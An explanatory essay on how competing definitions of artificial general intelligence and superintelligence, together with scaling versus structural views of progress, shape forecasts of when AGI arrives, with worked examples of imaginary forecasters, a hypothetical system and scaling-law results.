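# How the definition of general intelligence shapes forecasts of AGI and superintelligence

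## What do AGI, superintelligence and scaling mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, at about the human level. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than humans across virtually all domains. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal. People who follow the field closely disagree by years, sometimes decades, about when AGI will arrive, and they also disagree about whether superintelligence would come soon after. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from what each person counts as general intelligence and whether they think present methods can produce it.

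### Where the term AGI came from

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". It was the best suggestion Goertzel received, although he said in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that it lacked "a certain pizazz". He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007.

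Mark Gubrud had used the term "artificial general intelligence" before either man, in a 1997 article on future technologies and their dangers. He meant systems that could replace human brains in running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, whether or not they were conscious.

The obvious alternative to "AGI" in 2002 was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Goertzel objected that it implied existing systems were "weak", which seemed the wrong word for a chess champion like IBM's Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel liked "general" partly because it recalled the g factor, the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He acknowledged that "AGI" had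 weak points too, since no real system is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is. Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of it.

The term "AGI" had no fixed definition at first, and its meaning has changed since. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says researchers adopted the term because they were frustrated that the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers "AGI" as a put-down of everyone else's research. The original goal included physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later proposal, the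 "coffee test", asked a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots proved very bad at such tasks. Common definitions then dropped the physical world, Mitchell says. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

That change alone brings AGI closer, since a system that cannot find the coffee may still do excellent work at a keyboard. Others have tried to define AGI more exactly. In 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and scored AI models on them (Fortune, 2026). There is still no agreed standard. By September 2026, several laboratories were calling AGI imminent, and Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term had slipped.

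### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect that far surpasses the best human brains in nearly every field, with social skills and wisdom counting as well as scientific creativity. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* words the definition slightly differently, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

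Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires a machine to outperform the best human brains, so one that only matched a typical professional at everything would not qualify. Deep Blue would not qualify either, because it beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it has experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things no individual can, they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation.

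These definitions leave a large gap between AGI and superintelligence. Moving from one to the other is called takeoff, and how long it takes is a separate question from when AGI arrives. Many people who expect a short takeoff are thinking of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

### How a current model is made and used

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. Developers show the network examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's abilities come from this process and are not written in by hand.

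Most of the computing for this has traditionally gone into *pretraining*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes developers training a model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the model mostly learns by predicting what comes next. It predicts the next line of a chemistry textbook better if it has learned some chemistry. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

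*Post-training* adapts a model after its initial training. Developers may train the model on worked examples from a particular field. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones and a penalty for bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can practise on a huge number of problems without a person marking each one.

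The third ingredient is *reasoning at the time of use*. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, which takes extra computing for every question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then gave a made-up justification for each line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, ruled out the pencil and the candle because they had little to do with being high up or being drowned, and answered the coffee bean.

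Finally, developers connect the model to *tools* such as a web browser, a computer it can operate, or files where it can keep notes. Software that lets the model plan, act, look at the result and plan again turns it into an *agent*, which can pursue a goal for a long time with little human help.

In ordinary use, all this happens with the weights fixed. An agent that spends a week on a project may finish with a folder of notes, but its network is unchanged. Developers update models by giving them access to databases of recent facts and by training them further, which changes the weights for all users at once.

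### Scaling and structural capability

Scaling means improving AI by using more compute (computing power), more data and larger models while keeping broadly the same methods. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between these inputs and a model's performance. Algorithms also improve, so forecasters often measure *effective compute*, which counts doubling an algorithm's efficiency as doubling the hardware. A laboratory that triples its chips and halves the computation needed for a given result has six times the effective compute.

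How much of recent progress counts as scaling depends on how broadly one defines the word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most gains of the past decade came from larger training runs, but since January 2025 more of the gains have come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covers the latest findings of a Stanford University panel that reviews the field every five years. The panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021, but finds that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects gains in the next phase to come from better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning.

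If scaling means only bigger pretraining runs, the panel's next phase sounds like the end of scaling. If it also includes longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, some of that phase is still scaling, with the compute used elsewhere. The broader definition is more useful for forecasting, because forecasters need to know whether existing methods with more resources will be enough.

A structural capability is an ability that depends on how a system is built or learns, and that may not come from scaling. Three examples come up again and again:

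- *Continual learning* is learning from experience as it happens and keeping what one learns. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can be better at the job on Tuesday, without anyone retraining the whole workforce.
- A *world model* is an internal picture of how some environment works, good enough to predict what an action will do before taking it. A person carrying a full glass across a room has one.
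- *Long-term memory* is the ability to store things over months or years and recall the right one when it matters.

Current systems have something similar to each of these. Agents keep notes, developers retrain models, and a model that can say what happens to a dropped glass presumably represents something about glasses and floors. People disagree about whether these are early forms that will improve with more compute or substitutes that will eventually stop helping.

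On the *scaling view*, scaling with incremental improvements will produce AGI. On the *structural view*, AGI needs at least one structural capability that scaling will not supply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's approach, doubts scaling. According to R&D World, he told an audience that he had argued in 2022 that scaling "was not a law of the universe" and would not solve the core problems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a standard reference for the power of brute compute, has since written to congratulate Marcus on his case about the limits of language models.

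### From a definition to a date

A forecast of AGI needs a target and an estimate of how far away it is. The definition of AGI sets the target, and the estimate depends mostly on whether the forecaster expects a scaling or structural route to it. Together, the target and the estimate give a date and some expectation of what happens next.

Bostrom worked through an early example in the 1998 essay. He treated human-level AI as a step towards superintelligence, and estimated when it might arrive by asking when computers would match the brain's processing power. One estimate multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, for roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, extrapolated from the retina, whose work engineers already knew how to imitate, and came to 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5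 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, which moves the forecast by more than a decade.

Bostrom's route required software that could learn as well as hardware. He thought his forecast would be undermined if the brain turned out to rely on a very large amount of inborn wiring, different for each mental function, which is in effect a worry about structure. He also thought that backpropagation, a method for adjusting weights, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that, although today's models use it to adjust billions of weights.

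Three imaginary forecasters show how the parts come apart. Ruth, Daniel and Omar have all read the same papers in December 2026. They agree that AI agents can finish software tasks that take a person about one working day. They also accept an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the difficulty of such tasks doubles about every seven months. (The real rate may well be different by now, and software is not all of work, but the arithmetic is easier with one number.)

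Ruth and Daniel both define AGI as a system that can do any job a good remote employee can do, including projects that last half a year. Ruth holds the scaling view. Half a year is about 128 working days, which is seven doublings of one day. At seven months per doubling, that takes 49 months, so she forecasts AGI in early 2031. Daniel accepts her numbers but thinks they measure the wrong thing. He says an employee becomes a different worker after six months in a job, while a system with frozen weights stays the same even as it accumulates notes. He thinks AGI requires a working method of continual learning, which might be found next year or in 2045. His forecast therefore covers a wide range of dates, and another doubling on Ruth's chart barely changes it.

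Omar expects the same AI progress as Ruth, but he thinks her half-year threshold is silly. He would call a system AGI once it could handle a week's work in any office job. Five days is a little over two doublings from one day, or about 16 months, so he forecasts AGI for spring 2028. Their forecasts differ by almost three years only because they define AGI differently.

In real forecasts, people tend to differ on both counts at once. OpenAI executives said they were 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, published in September. A month later Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has also proposed a demanding "Einstein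 Test", which 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes as giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and seeing whether it can work out Einstein's 1905 discoveries, including special relativity, without hints. This high bar surely explains some of the gap between his forecast and OpenAI's. But his own estimate used to be five to ten years and was three to five at the start of 2026. A high bar cannot explain that change, which looks more like a revised view of how far away AGI is.

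The same two choices affect what people expect after AGI. Ruth thinks a system that can run a half-year project in any field can run one in AI research, so she expects superintelligence fairly soon after 2031. Omar expects superintelligence at the same time as Ruth, but he dates AGI to 2028, so he describes the transition between them as slow. Daniel's forecast is the least clear because it depends on whether continual learning is the only thing missing. If it is, whoever finds it will add it to systems that are already superhuman at some tasks, and superintelligence could follow quickly. If it is the first of several missing pieces, there might be another long wait after AGI.

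## What does each definition of general intelligence require?

Ruth and Omar, two of the imaginary forecasters, gave dates for AGI almost three years apart because Ruth's definition required a system to complete half-year projects and Omar's required only a week of office work. Definitions in the research literature differ in more than the length of the task. Some depend only on what a system can do, while others depend on how much practice it needed or on its internal makeup.

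This difference matters for scaling. With unlimited compute and data, present methods could presumably reach a high score on almost any fixed set of tasks, since developers could train a model on all of them. It is less clear that more compute and data would give these methods a way of learning, or an internal structure, that they lack. So for each definition, we need to check what it measures and whether scaling could satisfy it in principle, regardless of cost.

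### Reward across every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most mathematical definition. It reduces a range of expert definitions to one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that idea into a formula. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. A player that keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased is more intelligent than one that always guesses one.

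The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
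- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits have high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people, for example, would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

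A toy version has three environments and two agents. In the first environment, pressing the left button always earns a reward. In the second, only switching buttons earns a reward. The third is chess. The learner keeps statistics on which moves earned rewards, given the moves it had just made. The chess machine plays superb chess and can do nothing else. The complexities below are invented and far too small, since no 12-bit program could describe chess.

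| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Switch buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.1375. The chess machine scores 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. The learner's score is more than 500 times higher, although chess is by far the hardest of the three. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low too.

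A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so a machine's score does too. Suppose someone describes the same environments in a language built for board games, where chess is a one-bit command and the two button games take 11 and 13 bits. The chess machine now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.0005. Changing the language alters the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long programs. But the weights depend exponentially on length, so a description 11 bits shorter gets 2,048 times the weight.

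*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of language (strictly, of "universal Turing machine") gives it very nearly the highest possible score. Hutter thus helped to write both the definition and the most damaging result about it. The reply is that the languages in these proofs are unnatural. In one of them, the shortest program has more bits than the agent has moves in its lifetime. That seems a fair reason to reject the language, but nobody has found a natural one to replace it. A 2010 attempt to choose among universal Turing machines by how easily they can simulate one another ended with a proof that the method has no stable solution.

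There are other complaints. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while those at or below 100 almost completely decide the score (*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019)). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. And no program can compute K in general, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to look for a workable substitute. A related test, the C-Test, uses a computable kind of complexity to grade puzzles like those in IQ tests. It rates "a, d, g, j" at 9 and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" at 12. (The next letters are m and g.)

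Scaling could in principle produce a high score on this measure, because the formula doesn't depend on how the agent works. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Leike and Hutter show that such a table, which never learns anything, can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible score by storing enough of the opening moves of AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves it.

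Legg and Hutter's formula does not specify which score counts as human level. They were not even sure that people would score well, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the scale and places AGI at roughly the median human and superintelligence well above it, on the grounds that a significant gap matters more than the exact numbers. That is reasonable for discussing what lies beyond AGI, but a forecaster cannot use it to determine when AGI has been reached.

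### Levels of performance and breadth

Percentiles of human performance are an obvious way to set the missing threshold. In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, used them to define a scale usually known as "Levels of AGI". They separate performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many kinds of task it can do that well).

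At Level 1, "Emerging", a system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2, "Competent", starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3, "Expert", at the 90th and Level 4, "Virtuoso", at the 99th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises Level 5, "Superhuman", as outperforming everyone. The percentiles cover only adults with the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

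Narrow systems are rated on the same scale, but within one field. Morris and colleagues rated Siri as Competent and the spelling checker Grammarly as Expert. A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it is far better at a few. In September 2023 they put ChatGPT at Level 1, because it was Competent at short essays and simple programs but not at mathematics or getting facts right. No general system had reached Level 2 by then.

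Other definitions of AGI fall on different levels of the ladder. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits most older uses of the term, including Legg's, while they match OpenAI's definition to "Virtuoso AGI", two levels up. Two people who expect the same progress but use these different definitions can therefore give dates for AGI that differ by the time it takes to get from the 50th percentile to the 99th.

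To qualify under the framework, a system needs "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. It does not need a body or consciousness, and it can qualify before anyone deploys it.

This framework's definition depends on which tasks "most" refers to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, and that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five grades of generality as well.

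Morris and colleagues concede the first point, saying that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard set of tasks, which did not exist when they wrote. But a framework with several levels is harder to game than a single threshold. If somebody announces AGI, others can ask which level they mean, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the framework for that.

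Scaling could take a system up most of this ladder, but it is less clear that scaling would meet the requirement to learn new tasks. The definition doesn't specify what counts as learning a task. It could mean picking up the task from instructions and a few examples in a prompt, and today's models already do something like this. It could also mean getting better at a job over several months, which looks much more like continual learning, and then Daniel's doubts about frozen weights apply.

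### Economic work

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but requires only work at or above human level, and emphasises task performance rather than the independent pursuit of goals. A system that translates contracts exactly as well as a professional, but needs someone to hand it each document and check what the client wanted, would fit RAND's wording well but OpenAI's poorly.

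It is also unclear whether "work" includes physical work, such as building houses and nursing the sick. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

Other versions set an amount of money that an AI must earn. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a figure of $100 billion. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this figure as profit, while *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (Keep the Future Human) describes it as revenue. *A Definition of AGI* also notes that a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

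The charter's definition correctly excludes the iPhone, because a phone does not outperform people at most jobs. But the definition is harder to apply when prices change. If AI makes routine translation almost free, translation stops being a large part of economically valuable work, and the work that still pays well is increasingly the work AI cannot do. A system could therefore keep improving and never outperform people at most economically valuable work. The sensible solution is to use the list of jobs from a set date, such as 2018, the year of the charter, and ask how many of them a system can do.

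Morris and colleagues raise two further problems. Artistic and emotional abilities may have no clear price, and earning money requires deployment, which the law or customers may prevent for reasons unrelated to ability. The deployment problem goes away if one asks what a system *could* do, and Sarma and colleagues accordingly treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. The pricing problem is harder to dismiss, although a definition that leaves out abilities with no clear price is probably good enough for forecasting when AI will change the labour market.

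A much stricter standard is "top-human-expert-dominating AI", a system that outperforms the best specialists in their own fields on essentially all cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human sets nearly the same bar for "full" AGI, which must perform at or above top expert level at essentially everything and be able to acquire new skills and transfer them. It notes that no human meets this standard. Only a large group of leading experts would have that range between them.

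Matching the best expert in every field is an odd standard to call human-level, and a forecaster who adopts it will expect AGI much later than one who asks for a competent office worker. It also leaves a smaller gap between AGI and superintelligence, because a system slightly better than the best expert in every field comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The standard is still useful in practice because people have something to add until a system passes it, after which they may have nothing to add in jobs done mainly by computer or telephone.

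Scaling could in principle meet the charter's definition one occupation at a time, if developers can gather or generate enough practice for each. It is less clear that scaling could meet the stricter standard, because top experts often work on problems for which no training examples exist, and because *Keep the Future Human* explicitly includes efficient learning in that standard.

### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

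In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. He treats skill as a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. By this definition, an AGI must acquire new skills at least as well as a human does.

Suppose two players reach the same standard at a card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They would get the same mark on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. If the rules changed, the first player would probably be good at the new version within a week, while the second might need another five million games. Legg and Hutter make a similar comparison between Garry Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player under altered rules of chess, and Deep Blue, which would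 be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

Under this definition, skill gained from training data therefore counts for little or nothing. With enough examples, a developer can reach a high standard at any task chosen in advance, in the extreme case by storing every answer in a table. The result reflects the developer's work and the amount of data. The giant look-up table that passes Legg and Hutter's test fails this one because it cannot acquire new skills.

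Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, traces Chollet's measure of intelligence to Legg and Hutter's. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, so Bennett considers both highly subjective. His own standard is a system that adapts as generally as a human scientist, and he counts the energy it uses to adapt as well as the data.

The more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as experience. A model that has read a large part of the internet may learn a new task from three examples. If its pretraining counts as experience, it learns very slowly, because no child reads that much. But a child also starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If pretraining is the model's equivalent of evolution, learning from three examples is remarkably fast. Chollet's definition accounts for the knowledge a system starts with, but someone still has to decide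 whether pretraining counts as that knowledge or as experience.

The number of examples a system needs to learn a job matters more to an employer when new jobs appear often. If the work rarely changes, a system that can already do every job is equally useful however many examples it needed. In research, or in a business whose products change every year, somebody is always facing a problem with few precedents, and a system that learns slowly will perform poorly on it.

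Scaling therefore cannot satisfy this definition just by adding skills, but it could if larger models also need fewer examples to learn something new. Bennett is doubtful, writing that scale will eventually work, "but eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". The ARC-AGI puzzles, which grew out of Chollet's paper, provide an experimental test of whether scaling works.

### A profile of human abilities

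For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI counts as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult", and they divide that adult's abilities into ten domains. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and seeing which results rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Unlike a single score for learning, the separate domain scores show which human abilities a system lacks.

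| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
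| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of those points, and sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked, account for another 10. Scores did not change in three domains. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which includes tasks such as recalling the ending of a draft novel the user had shown them the day before. Both earned none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). On speed, both earned points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for quick reactions or moving a pointer.

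In August 2026 the framework's website still listed only these two scores (Hendrycks and colleagues), and both models are now old. The table is good evidence of where models lost points in 2025, but not of how many they would lose today.

The total depends heavily on the weights. Doubling the weight of the two long-term memory domains, for example, would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weightings would be reasonable. They also recommend publishing the whole profile of scores because the total can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory, which would be a kind of amnesia.

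A deeper worry is that psychologists designed these tests to tell people apart. People who take IQ tests can already recognise faces, remember yesterday and find their way around, so the tests don't need to measure those abilities. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a machine built for standard IQ tests might score respectably on them but be almost useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by also testing ordinary abilities, including memory of earlier conversations. They also define tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so graders can rephrase or replace a question if a model seems to have learned the answers. But this means two graders may give the same system different scores.

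In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the one just described, cover too little of human cognition and compare machines with people too loosely. The Google DeepMind team, which again includes Morris and Legg, also lists ten faculties, but a different ten, which cover attention, social cognition, planning and self-control (under "executive functions"), and a system's knowledge of its own thinking. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's profile would then show what share of those people it beats on each faculty. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, partly because good tests for attention, learning and social cognition are scarce.

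The two teams disagree about whether workarounds for poor memory should count toward a system's score, a choice that could change the score by 10 points or more. Many systems make up for poor memory by keeping notes, searching files or processing a very long text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They accept the awkward consequence that adding a tool can make a system count as more intelligent, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent.

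Under the first approach, scaling may well stall at about 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory could be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, which is a structural capability. Under the second, a well-organised folder of notes might be enough. I expect the argument over whether a system "really" remembers to become heated once it has full scores on everything else in the profile.

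### Lists of necessary structures

A system can meet every definition so far through some kind of performance. The last family of definitions names properties that a general intelligence must have, whatever its test results. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 of these properties in eight groups. Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, draws on law, anthropology and economics as well as AI research.

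One requirement is symbol grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. An AI researcher asks whether a model's internal symbols connect to anything except other symbols. An anthropologist notes that people build concepts through their bodies and senses. A lawyer adds that an agent whose words aren't connected to the shared world cannot be a witness or sign a contract, and an economist says that it cannot take part in a market.

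Bakshi started with thirty candidate properties and applied four tests. A property had to be necessary for any general intelligence, not only for humans. It also could not follow from another property on the list, had to belong to a level of description that no other property covered, and needed support from at least two independent fields. He then argues that the properties are "non-reducible". For example, one cannot restate a fact about contracts as a fact about computation, much as no physical description picks out everything that counts as money. He concludes from this that scaling alone cannot produce AGI.

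Humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, so it is hard to tell which of their traits it requires and which they merely happen to have. Bakshi's first test is meant to exclude the ones they merely happen to have. But applying it requires a judgement about minds nobody has seen, so the test mostly restates the problem.

The step from non-reducibility to scaling is also weak. Economics may not be reducible to physics, but physical processes still produced every economy. Similarly, one training process might produce several properties that need separate descriptions. Bakshi does acknowledge that some items may turn out to be reducible, or solvable by systems already in development, and he makes five predictions with conditions that would refute them.

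General intelligence can also be defined by a single requirement, a core faculty for learning unfamiliar subjects. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, with brains about a third of the size, yet only humans learn to play the violin, file tax returns and design bridges, none of which they evolved to do. Perhaps humans have a core learning faculty that chimpanzees lack or have only weakly. Under this definition, a machine could have general intelligence and still be worse than a person at most jobs, at least at first.

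Sceptics can reply that much of the difference is cultural. A person raised alone on an island would not invent the violin, and Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people are clever mainly because they inherit what earlier generations worked out. But chimpanzees raised among humans do not learn to play the violin either, so something in the individual must make that inheritance possible.

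Comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't settle whether scaling is enough to produce general intelligence. If the human advantage comes mostly from a larger brain of much the same design, it is an encouraging precedent for larger models. But if a new mechanism is responsible, more compute may only produce a model that knows a great deal and still lacks the abilities that set humans apart.

### One system under all six definitions

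Heron is a hypothetical system whose developers trained it on practice tasks from every common office job. Its weights have stayed fixed since then, but it keeps tidy notes. Out of 1,000 cognitive tasks, it beats 90% of skilled adults on 800 and falls below the median on the other 200, most of which involve something unfamiliar. The best specialists still beat it in their own fields. It needs 20,000 practice games to play a newly invented card game as well as a person does after an afternoon.

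Legg and Hutter's formula would give Heron a score, if anyone could compute it, but would not determine whether Heron is generally intelligent. On the Levels ladder, Heron looks like an Expert AGI because it reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks, though someone who takes the requirement to learn new tasks seriously could disagree. It probably meets OpenAI's definition if physical work does not count, but it is not top-human-expert-dominating AI.

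Chollet's definition rules Heron out because of the card game. Suppose Heron gets full marks on the ten-domain profile except for long-term memory storage and the single point for working out unstated rules from feedback. It would score 89%, or 99% if the graders accept its notes as memory. Bakshi would want to check Heron against all 23 properties before looking at its test results. Someone looking for a core faculty would return to the card game and ask whether Heron is learning slowly or just memorising one more thing.

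If the developers had ten times the compute and spent another year on the same methods, Heron would overtake the specialists in many more fields, and the number of weak tasks would fall from 200 to 50. Its position would improve on the Levels ladder and on both economic definitions. The 89% figure would change only if the graders changed their minds about the notes. Whether Chollet's verdict changed would depend on how many practice games Heron needed to learn a newly invented card game, which cannot be inferred from these gains.

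## Why might scaling be enough?

More compute would improve Heron, the hypothetical office system, at most of its jobs, but it might still need thousands of games to learn a new card game. People who hold the scaling view expect enough compute to fix that too. Their argument has four premises:

1. More compute, more data and larger models reduce prediction error by a predictable amount.
2. As prediction error falls, models gain a wider range of abilities.
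3. Those abilities will eventually include everything AGI requires.
4. Developers can keep increasing the inputs for long enough to get there.

If all four are true, scaling produces AGI. There is much better evidence that prediction error falls predictably than there is for the rest.

### Prediction error falls predictably

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* measures its prediction error, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

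Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, adjustable weights). When nothing else limited performance, doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5% across a huge range of sizes. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size.

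*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), based on over 400 trained models, found instead that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including a gain of more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

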